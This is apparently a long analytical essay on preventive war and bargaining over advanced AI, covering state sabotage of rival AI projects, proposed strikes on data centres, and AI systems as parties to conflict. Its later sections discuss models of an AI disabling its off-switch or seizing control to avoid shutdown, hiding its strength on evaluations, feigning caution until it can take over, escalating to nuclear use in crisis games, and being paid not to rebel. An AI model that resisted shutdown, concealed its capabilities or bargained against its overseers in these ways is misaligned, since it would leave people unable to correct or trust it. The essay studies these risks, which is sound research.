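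Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous technology or an AI that does not do what people intend. In the illustration, suppose each country's sabotage also creates a shared risk that costs each of them 1.5. Attacking a peaceful rival now brings 2.5, while holding back brings 3. Attacking a hostile rival brings −2, while holding back brings −1.5. Each country does best to hold back, whatever the other does, as long as the shared cost of each country's sabotage exceeds 1.

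A shared danger can restrain countries in this way only if they recognise it and believe their own actions increase it. If leaders thought the danger came entirely from the other side's carelessness, they might see sabotage as a way to reduce it. A government worried about humans losing control of AI could therefore favour an agreement or an attack, depending on whose AI it distrusts.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the decision to race but leaves out sabotage. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of speed, both are likely to accelerate. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more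 stable.

In this model, the country that comes second still gains something because it can adopt the technology once the other has developed it. This describes rivals competing for markets and influence well, but it fits poorly when a state expects its rival to destroy or subjugate it. The model therefore doesn't help predict whether such a state would choose war.

### When preventive attack is most likely

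In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They concluded that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms, and that an attack seems more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

Powell's model suggests why the leading state might attack, rather than the desperate laggard usually pictured. A state with a monopoly is a declining power if its rivals are about to catch up, and its advantage may let it attack with little destruction. Suppose AGI gives the leader, A, a 95% chance of winning a fight that would destroy only 10 of the 100 units at stake. A expects 85.5 from attacking now. If its rival, B, catches up and has an even chance of winning, B will expect 45 from fighting,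 so A can get at most 55 by waiting. A therefore has a strong motive to attack, even though it expects to win and does not want mutual destruction.

Before anyone has AGI, by contrast, a laggard that attacked would be taking on a strong opponent, perhaps one with nuclear weapons, to prevent a shift that might not happen. Its fear of losing would have to outweigh both the damage from a war and its doubts about the technology.

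Leaders' beliefs about AI are therefore very important. Discussing the RAND version of the research, the newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers. Explaining how powerful AI could become helps leaders prepare, but it may also make those who are convinced more willing to attack. Keeping leaders uninformed would be a poor solution, since they would have less reason to negotiate and might suddenly find out how powerful AI could become during a crisis.

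### An American report considers strikes

Most writers on MAIM imagine China sabotaging an American project. *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also considers an American response if China seems likely to reach AGI first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official under President Obama. The report recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out under what circumstances and how Washington might try to keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China has it first.

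The possible interventions include military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, even before China completes it. Stokes called this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site. He was less worried about cyberattacks, which he said "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. That may be true of minor attacks, but it is much less certain for a cyberattack that seriously set back China's most important AI project.

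Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because a government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence. This is a good argument against strikes, because if that conversion is slow or uncertain, a strike would risk a great-power war to prevent a loss that might never happen.

华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese-language news site, reports that William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed countries. He said that attacking them over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless. The commentary acknowledges that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argues that openly discussing such attacks poisons relations.

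The Chinese news item *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (看看新闻, 2026) carried a response from Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, under a headline that attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety. These reactions show how people in the other country can see a proposal meant as contingency planning as a threat, though they don't reveal what the Chinese government thinks. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States would use force to keep its lead, they have more reason to fear what it would do with a decisive lead, and their *L* may rise.

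### Does any government prefer war to a rival's lead?

There is little public evidence that any government prefers mutual destruction to losing control over AI. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. CNAS's report likewise concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

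Governments' past behaviour supports the same conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that a strong state will attack a weaker one's project to prevent a future threat, but not that the United States would attack a project in a country able to destroy American cities. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided any major direct war. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 came during a war that had already begun for other reasons.

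Hendrycks and colleagues use the slogan "Better dead than Red" to suggest how officials might come to tolerate a large risk of losing human control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. But tolerating a risk of disaster and carrying out sabotage that might lead to war are both compatible with an *L* below 0. It would be stronger evidence if a government prepared to attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project while expecting full-scale retaliation, and turned down a believable offer to limit both sides' projects.

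Such a government would have good reasons to hide its preparations, so the lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring. Its preference might also not appear until late. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why states were not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop one another's AI progress. Perhaps they do not yet believe a rival is close to a decisive lead. Mazarr allows that this could change if a single, obvious threshold forced one of them to face the prospect of strategic defeat.

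## AI systems as a party that might fight rather than yield

A government that yields to a rival usually keeps its people and some hope of recovery, but an AI system with goals of its own might keep nothing. If its developers discover goals they did not intend, they will probably retrain the system or shut it down, whether it yields or fights and loses. Yielding and mutual destruction are then about equally bad for it, so its *L* is close to 0. The brinkmanship formula implies that such a system would accept any risk of ruin short of certainty rather than yield.

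Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a self-interested AI would gain by disabling its off-switch. In one example, the AI earns one unit of reward per period, values each period at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance per period that people will shut it down. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units to the AI, and taking over is worth 99 minus the cost of fighting, so it gains by taking over if that cost is less than about 49. People who know this have a reason to shut it down first, so Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace unless the AI would be worse off fighting than cooperating.

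The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would need a 51% chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile, even if fighting caused no losses. The result also depends heavily on the risk of shutdown. If that risk fell to 0.1% per period, cooperating would be worth 91 units, and a takeover would be worthwhile only if it caused the AI losses of less than 8 units. A believable promise to keep the system running could therefore remove much of its motive for a takeover, but few developers would want to make that promise to a system they distrust.

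### Why people and AI systems might fail to settle

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He sets aside far stronger systems because they would not bargain with people. He expects poor measurement, shifts in power and a lack of shared limits to make war unusually likely.

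It is hard to measure who would win a war between people and AI systems, because scores on tests of AI ability are weak evidence and no such war has ever happened. But Goldstein acknowledges that two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. His argument therefore also needs people and AI systems to interpret the same evidence differently, or people to be overconfident. Overconfidence alone would not prevent a deal in the running example, where a fight destroys 40 of the 100 at stake. Even if people were certain of victory, a settlement would be possible as long as the AI put its own chances of winning at two-thirds or less. The greater danger is probably that people who see AI as only a tool would never make an offer.

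Better tests would help only if the AI did its best on them, and a system planning to rebel has a reason to hide its strength. Good information may not be enough either. In one of Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Gemini 3 Flash noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast something milder than what followed, and it lost.

The argument about shifting power is stronger. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers add data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. By Powell's reasoning, people would be the declining side and would have a motive to attack early. Some of the most likely disputes would also be about power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and permission to improve itself would strengthen it, so a compromise on either would change what each side could demand next.

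Unlike the rise of a rival state, the rise of AI depends largely on what people choose to build. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI abilities, which would work if competing companies and governments all kept to the limit. The AI that grows stronger may also be a later model with different goals from the current one. An AI that expects its developers to replace it is a declining power, which gives it a motive to rebel early but also to make a deal while it still has something to offer.

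Goldstein's third problem is a lack of what Schelling called focal points. These are obvious stopping places that both sides recognise without discussing them, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3, so each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for its restraint, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

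This problem affects how far a war would spread more than whether it would start. Language models also learn from human writing, so they may recognise many of the same limits as people. Payne found that all three of his models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold, but they seldom stopped there, and tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games. A limit on attacking data centres might hold better, because both sides would need them, at least until the AI could build and run its own.

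None of Goldstein's arguments requires an AI that prefers ruin to defeat, because he keeps Fearon's assumption that war costs both sides.

### How training could make an AI spiteful

Training could also give an AI a preference for harming its rivals. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. Two of them came up earlier. Spite can serve as a commitment device, because others give in to a system that will bear heavy losses to hurt them, and it can help a system get selected when developers keep whichever one scores highest relative to the others.

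The third route is imitation. A model trained on the behaviour of people who retaliate when it does them no good may learn a preference for retaliation. The fourth is faulty generalisation, in which a trait that was harmless in training becomes dangerous elsewhere. For example, a group of AIs might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Since none betrays another, the punishment never occurs in training, so training doesn't correct its severity.

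The proposed remedies follow from these causes. Developers could score systems on absolute performance, reward them for benefiting others, and use fewer zero-sum games. They could also filter vengeful examples out of the training data and search for situations that provoke spite so they can penalise it. But an AI needs some willingness to punish, or others will exploit it, and no good test yet separates useful punishment from spite.

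A less spiteful AI may also get worse deals, since moderate spite wins a party a larger share if its rival knows about it. Macé and colleagues expect this loss to be small, because rivals will often not know how spiteful an AI is or will already have committed to a position. They also expect their remedies to matter most when developers have failed to give an AI the right goals, in which case people have less reason to mind if it bargains badly.

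The first of these replies weakens part of Macé and colleagues' own case. If rivals rarely notice spite, it is a poor commitment device, and training should seldom favour it as one, unless agents that play each other thousands of times in training learn more about one another than strangers do later. Macé and colleagues are also not confident that developers can reduce spite in an AI whose other goals have gone wrong.

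### What language models do in games of punishment and crisis

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offers some experimental support for the imitation route. It induced different emotions in language models, then put them in the responder's position in the ultimatum game. Most models refused unfair offers more often when made sad or disgusted, as people do. The game is so widely studied that the models may have reproduced results in their training data, but behaviour learned that way could still cause harm.

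In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 4,068 agents, built from four language models, with 1,017 people. Each participant watched someone divide 30 points with another player, and could then spend up to 9 of their own 10 points to punish the divider by wiping out the divider's share. The models punished far more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing took more points. The models punished much more often once the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and the number of points required affected their decisions less.

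When punishment requires the largest sacrifice, punishing a 16–14 split means giving up 9 points to destroy 16. Someone who did that purely out of spite would have a spite weight of at least 0.56. But the models were bystanders enforcing fairness, and their points could not be exchanged for anything. All four models are several generations old, and the two that reasoned before answering were more sensitive to how many points they would lose, so the tendency to punish may be weaker in newer systems.

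A model can also turn hostile during a game. In a transcript from *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B cooperated at first, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. This fits Levine's account of people, in which hostility depends on how the other player behaves, though one transcript is not enough to tell how common this behavior is.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about sovereignty over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the scenario's framing emphasised coercion. Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score in the recorded games while telling few detectable lies, so software that monitors an AI only for deception would have missed the escalation.

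Payne's crisis games come closest to addressing the question of mutual destruction. The models could choose from eight concessions but never chose one. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In one contest over resources, with a deadline approaching, Gemini threatened to launch its whole arsenal at its opponent's cities, saying "we either win together or perish together." Taken literally, this is a claim to have a positive *L*. Gemini may have been bluffing, since its actions often differed from what it had announced. But in another game it deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it was the only model to do so.

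These games may exaggerate how readily a model would choose catastrophe. They recorded a winner and a loser, so a model about to lose had little reason to prefer an orderly defeat to a catastrophe. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down whatever it does is in the same position.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

One way to change that position is to give the AI something to lose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AI systems for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to safety checks. This is impractical for an AI that simply wants as many resources as possible. If it has an even chance of taking over the universe, people must offer it more than half the universe, and it might not believe such an offer.

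The proposal is therefore to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Forethought recommends a specific formula, in which having *w* dollars is worth

1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

The AI gets a utility of 0 from having nothing and at most 1 from any amount of money. If rebellion has a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, its expected utility is at most 0.5. A sure payment of $70 has a utility slightly above 0.5, so the AI takes the payment.

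In practice, the AI may doubt that people will pay. If it thinks the chance is 51%, the offer has to rise to about $394, which Forethought calculates amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The table gives results from the same formula for other cases.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay as promised | Payment a risk-averse AI needs | Share of the universe a risk-neutral AI needs |
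| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | $70 | 50% |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | $295 | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | No payment is enough | No share is enough |

Payment also changes the AI's *L*. Yielding in return for a guaranteed $394 is worth 0.98 to the AI, so *L* is −0.98. The AI should then back down from any contest in which the shared risk of ruin exceeds 2%.

Risk aversion makes an AI safer only if yielding leaves it better off than ruin would. If yielding left it worse off, the same formula could make it more dangerous. A debt of $500 is worth about −147 on this scale, so if ruin would leave the AI with nothing and yielding would be as bad for it as that debt, its *L* would be about 147. Forethought gives a related warning that an AI that cares only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent an even worse future.

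Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than work for a larger but less certain wage. Even with a ten-thousandth of the recommended risk aversion, an AI would need to be paid about $1,000 a day, which is probably less than its work is worth.

### Whether training can produce this caution

Most AI systems are becoming less cautious about risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 as worth about 9.5, close to its average payout of 10. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose, so caution evidently does not have to disappear as models improve. Mikaelson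 and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

Developers can also train AI systems directly to be risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including Forethought's formula, and trained four open models to behave like that character. The training used open-ended situations and did not include the multiple-choice gambles used in the main test. Both Gemma models came close to matching a copy given the description in its prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

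The results changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the format, for instance by hiding the gamble inside a larger task. The best versions of the two Qwen models then made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples of the original test. For the Gemma models, training on worked examples did at least as well. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to detect excessive caution, and all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

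Zhang and colleagues found that the caution a model learned from small gambles partly carried over to astronomically large ones. But those gambles were hypothetical, and nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to take over. An AI that already had ambitious goals and understood its situation might also pretend to be cautious until it had that chance.

### Giving an AI what costs little

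Some unintended goals may be easy to satisfy without money. For instance, an AI might mainly want high scores from the program that grades its work. Developers could promise it a nearly perfect score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. They would not need to let those scores affect the model they deploy. The AI would then gain very little from a takeover and could lose what it already had.

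This might also make the AI more useful. A system that no longer has to chase its score has less reason to cheat on work that people find hard to check, such as safety research. But it might also stop trying hard. Developers would have to find out what it wants, and an AI that expects them to punish it for its answer has a reason to deny wanting anything.

The worst case is an AI with mixed motives, such as one that mostly wants high scores but also has some desire for lasting power. Once the scores are guaranteed, the desire for power may determine most of what it does. Fear of losing the scores would still restrain it, but only while it thought its developers could catch it.

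### Systems that payment would not move

No payment deters an AI that is more confident of winning than of getting paid. A system that puts its chance of victory at 99.9% would have to be even more certain that people would keep their promises. Forethought replies that less powerful systems will come first, including the same system at an earlier stage of training. These systems would have to consider that a rebellion might fail, or that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test. People could pay them to reveal their real goals and to help make later systems safe. This is a good reason to start offering deals early, but early deals help only if developers slow down when a system reveals something alarming.

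If $70 is enough to keep an AI loyal, outsiders such as criminals or rival AIs can afford to bribe it. Forethought answers that a cautious AI cares more about an offer's reliability than its size. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is no more than 50% likely to pay at all, it will stay loyal even if the outsider offers the whole universe. Developers would therefore have to keep their promises consistently, and testing AI systems with fake offers could undermine the trust the scheme depends on.

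An AI must also want something the payment can buy. Forethought points out that money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, but safety checks would limit how the AI could spend them. A purely spiteful AI would want to spend its payment on the harm those checks are meant to prevent, and an unforgiving one would reject any settlement except its own.

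## Reducing what the losing side stands to lose

An AI system may settle for wages or high scores, but a government whose rival is about to control a decisive AI will care first about whether its country will survive. The more survivable defeat looks to the government, the lower its loss weight, *L*. If *L* falls to zero, the government no longer has a reason to destroy the resource.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They do not ask it to stop building powerful AI. They argue that reassurance would benefit the United States as well as its adversaries, because a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a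 war against the Soviet Union.

### Why a promise is hard to believe

An American promise of restraint would have to hold in a future very different from the present. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt the United States today, but it might mean little once AI had multiplied the country's economy. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a new president may be more aggressive than the one who made the promise, or the same president may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

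A game in the paper's appendix shows how large the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be. Only the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It first agrees to suffer a penalty if it tramples its rival. The rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leading state gains its advantage and decides whether to use it.

In this game, peace is worth 0 to both sides. Suppose war is worth −40 to each, and an aggressive state would gain 100 by dominating its rival. If the penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate is 60, the aggressive state still gains 40 by breaking it, so the rival has no reason to trust the promise. The penalty has to be at least 100, the whole gain from domination. If the aggressive state thought it had an even chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty would have to be at least 200.

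Accepting a penalty does not usually show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state would also accept one to avoid an attack. The exception is an aggressive state that would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up. In the example, such a state would refuse a penalty of more than 140, which would reveal that it is aggressive. Its rival would then attack, so the test would lead to the war that reassurance was supposed to prevent.

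### Four ways to pay for credibility

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that a state might accept to make itself believable.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the cost is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
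| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if the cost is large enough |

Sunk costs can even deter a restrained state from offering reassurance without deterring an aggressive one. If reassurance required giving up 60 in advance, an aggressive state would do it, because it would still end up 40 ahead after dominating its rival. A restrained state would lose 60, which is more than the 40 it would lose in a war.

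Governments most often commit themselves to a promise by staking their reputations on it, but that may not be enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed their cooperation. That state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since a country that could prosper peacefully might not want to rule the world as a tyrant. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough by itself.

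The task is easier when the rival is unsure what the leading state will do. According to the appendix, the rival should hold back if the chance of aggression is at most the cost of war divided by the loss from being trampled. This threshold is about 14% for the state in the earlier example that feared being trampled, so the United States would not have to prove its good intentions beyond doubt.

Patell and Guest use this formula to show that a possible change of leaders can undo a promise. But a penalty larger than anything the next leader could gain from domination will restrain that leader as well.

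### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, each too weak alone. Diplomatic assurances are easy to give, but regular contact would help rivals notice if American aims changed. The president could also appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Mazarr similarly suggests that Washington adopt a formal doctrine of not pre-empting China's AI progress, though he accepts that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem on their own.

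AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their systems should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, both in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A system that followed such a specification would refuse to help crush another state. Whoever controlled the system could retrain it, so the government could also require audits and a public process for changing the specification. These rules could make a change of policy slower and easier for rivals to see, though they would not stop a determined president.

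Congress could take a larger part in decisions to attack. Presidents have sometimes begun limited military action without its approval, citing their own constitutional powers. A law requires them to report such action within 48 hours and end it within 60 days, but a first strike with AI-designed weapons might be over before Congress heard about it. Even a reform bill from 2014 might not have covered a quick attack by machines, because it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

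Patell and Guest propose that presidents consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. They would also tighten the exceptions that let presidents delay reporting covert action, and end the waivers that limit what Congress learns about the most secret weapons programmes. However, new rules for AI-derived weapons could persuade rivals that such weapons are coming.

### Giving up the means to crush a rival

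A more ambitious approach is to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that can but refuse to, even for their own government. Nobody can yet do either reliably. Users find ways around refusals, general scientific research can lead to weapons, and a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor. Rivals would need to inspect the known systems and be convinced that there were no secret ones. If the restrictions were permanent, people might also be unable to correct an AI that had the wrong goals.

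Weapons could also be built with limits on when or where they work. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up much of the American arsenal, or rivals would worry about the rest. Their owner could also fake an attack to unlock them, or an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. A limit based on location would be easier to trust, since a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to track its own position.

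The United States could also place assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the United States broke its promise. If the United States got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using computer chips, which the United States could leave abroad indefinitely and use remotely, but which the host country could seize or destroy.

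By the appendix's rule, though, losing the chips would have to hurt the United States at least as much as dominating its rival would help it. A state with a decisive advantage might also take the chips back by force. It would have to seize them at the same moment it attacked its rival, because the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of trouble.

The third proposal is automatic degradation, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Under it, United Nations sanctions would return automatically if any participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to prevent this. Sanctions restored by mistake do economic damage, but a false alarm that triggered the switch could weaken a country's defences during a crisis, so its enemies would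 have a reason to cause one.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today. And if a state could bind itself reliably, its rivals might threaten preventive war to extract promises that go well beyond respecting their survival.

### Outside guarantees in civil wars

Civil wars pose a similar problem, because a side that disarms under a peace deal cannot defend itself if the other side breaks the deal. In *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter counted 29 major civil wars between 1940 and 1992. The two sides negotiated seriously in 17 and signed a settlement in 13, but only eight settlements lasted five years. By comparison, negotiations between American unions and employers succeed 85% of the time, although failure there does much less harm than a war.

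Whether a civil war could be settled seemed to depend on outside protection. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) uses a broader list of 41 wars. All six in which an outside power guaranteed the sides' safety ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the other 35. In those two, Colombia and Yemen, neither side had an organised army of its own to disband.

According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the peace and enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement. It also has to show its resolve, for example by stationing troops where an attack would draw them in. Britain did this in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, agreeing in 1979 to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe called their presence in his fighters' assembly areas "really vital". He had said earlier that he would rather his opponent, Ian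 Smith, hold every seat in parliament than control the army.

Generous terms without a guarantor failed to produce a settlement in Nigeria's civil war. The government offered the Ibo, who were fighting for an independent Biafra, an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but they still feared persecution after the war.

Six cases are too few to establish that guarantees always work. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last. Walter also counted a massive foreign ground force as a guarantee if it brought peace, which builds part of the result into the definition. Johnson (2020), in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, examined 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015, and found no consistent benefit from clauses inviting peacekeepers.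 But a clause in a settlement may not lead to a strong force being deployed, so this finding does not directly contradict Walter's.

### Guaranteeing the loser a share of power

In her 2002 book *Committing to Peace*, Walter argued that fighters need guarantees of outside protection while they disarm and of a share of power in the first government afterwards. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, distinguished political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing in their study of 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation. In a later book, they found that the strongest settlements combined all four.

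Among 16 agreements that shared or divided military power, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, found that peace was significantly more likely to last if the parties fully carried out those terms.

Johnson compared lasting power-sharing arrangements with temporary ones. In an otherwise average conflict, the estimated chance that fighting would end was 58% without power-sharing, 94% if constitutional changes guaranteed the rebels or their communities lasting representation, and 22% if the deal offered only a coalition until the next election.

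A temporary coalition may be worse than none because rebels who expect to lose the election that follows have a reason to return to war before they disarm. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi abandoned a peace agreement after his opponent finished well ahead in the first round of the 1992 presidential election. Burundi's later settlement gave its Tutsi minority extra seats and required a two-thirds majority for major laws, so the Tutsi would keep some power whoever won.

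These percentages may exaggerate what power-sharing achieves, because governments may offer lasting shares of power mainly in conflicts that are already easier to end. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* warns that earlier research paid too little attention to such reverse causation, and Bormann and colleagues describe the existing findings as inconclusive or even contradictory. Johnson found no clear sign that particular conditions led parties to choose power-sharing, but that test could only detect differences recorded in the data.

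### When nobody is stronger than the winner

By Walter's standard, a guarantor must be at least as strong as the side it may have to punish. No state or alliance could meet that standard against a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Allies could promise in advance to defend the loser, but the promise would lose its value once the winner gained its advantage, which is when the loser would need it.

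The danger would also last longer than in most civil wars. Peacekeepers mainly have to protect the two sides until a new government and army exist, but a country without comparable AI might remain vulnerable indefinitely.

Even a small remaining danger could be too much. Walter observed that a disarmament plan that is 95% safe may look acceptable on paper but not to the people who would die if it failed. The formula for the rival's decision gives a similar result. If the state in the earlier example rated being trampled at −10 instead of −3, its threshold would fall from 14% to just under 5%, and it would reject a plan with a 5% risk of failure.

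Outside guarantees work better in disputes inside a company. Courts and governments are still stronger than any AI developer, so a faction that gives up control can rely on them to enforce contracts and protect its seats on the board. This would change only if its AI made the company powerful enough to defy the state.

In a conflict between states, the loser would need protection that did not depend on a stronger outsider. The mediation guide *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024) lists self-enforcing agreements as an alternative to external guarantees, in which political, military and territorial power-sharing provides checks and balances. But a seat on an AI oversight committee would offer little protection if the winner could dissolve the committee, just as seats in parliament meant little to Mugabe without control of the army. The loser would have to keep something the winner needed,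 perhaps through joint ownership of the project.

### A way out for leaders

A country may survive a defeat that would ruin its leader. Suppose a settlement would leave a losing country with 60 out of 100, while fighting on has a 10% chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The country should settle, since fighting on is worth only 10 on average. But a ruler who expects to go to prison after either a settlement or a defeat can avoid it only by winning, so he will fight on. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

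Exile can give such a ruler a reason to stop. If the ruler values safe exile at 30% as much as staying in power, accepting an exile offer is better than fighting on with a 10% chance of victory, provided the offer has more than a one-third chance of holding. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. The prosecution brought some justice to his victims, but it gave other rulers a reason to doubt such offers. The threat of prosecution may deter some crimes, but it can prolong a war once a ruler has committed them and is losing.

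An amnesty has a similar weakness if the government can later withdraw it. Johnson found that amnesty clauses had no consistent effect, though the study looked at whole rebel groups and not at their leaders' private calculations.

An escape route should also depend on leaving the resource intact. Zimbabwe's settlement was less frightening to white residents because it let them keep dual citizenship with Britain, which gave them somewhere to go if the new government turned on them. But if a ruler could go into equally comfortable exile after wrecking the country's data centres, the ruler would also have less to lose by wrecking them. Microsoft's job offers similarly made it easier for OpenAI staff to threaten to leave. A host country could instead promise protection only if the ruler handed over the data centres undamaged.

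### Paying the loser a share of the benefits

Once a country is fairly confident that it will survive, a share in the benefits of AI can make defeat more attractive. Patell and Guest note that other countries would gain if the United States used powerful AI to fight disease. A winner could go further and promise its rival cheap access to AI services or part of the income from them. In the race model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, this would reduce *W*, the proportion of the benefit that the winner keeps.

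However, payment is a poor substitute for safety. Suppose again that a state rates being trampled at −3, destruction at 0 and having control at 1. The table shows how good a peaceful defeat would have to be for the state to rate losing control as highly as destruction.

| Chance that the winner tramples the loser | Value that a peaceful defeat must have |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
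| 20% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.00 |

If the losing side faced a 25% chance of being trampled, it would prefer losing to mutual destruction only if a peaceful defeat were as good as having control. At 40%, a peaceful defeat would have to be twice as good as control, which no realistic payment could achieve. At 5%, even a modest share would be enough.

Economic growth could make such a share cheap for the winner. If AI made its economy ten times larger, 5% of the new economy would equal half of the old one, so a winner with a little goodwill might pay generously. But the same growth would make fines a weak deterrent, because a rich winner would hardly notice them. An aggressive winner could therefore stop paying without fear of the consequences.

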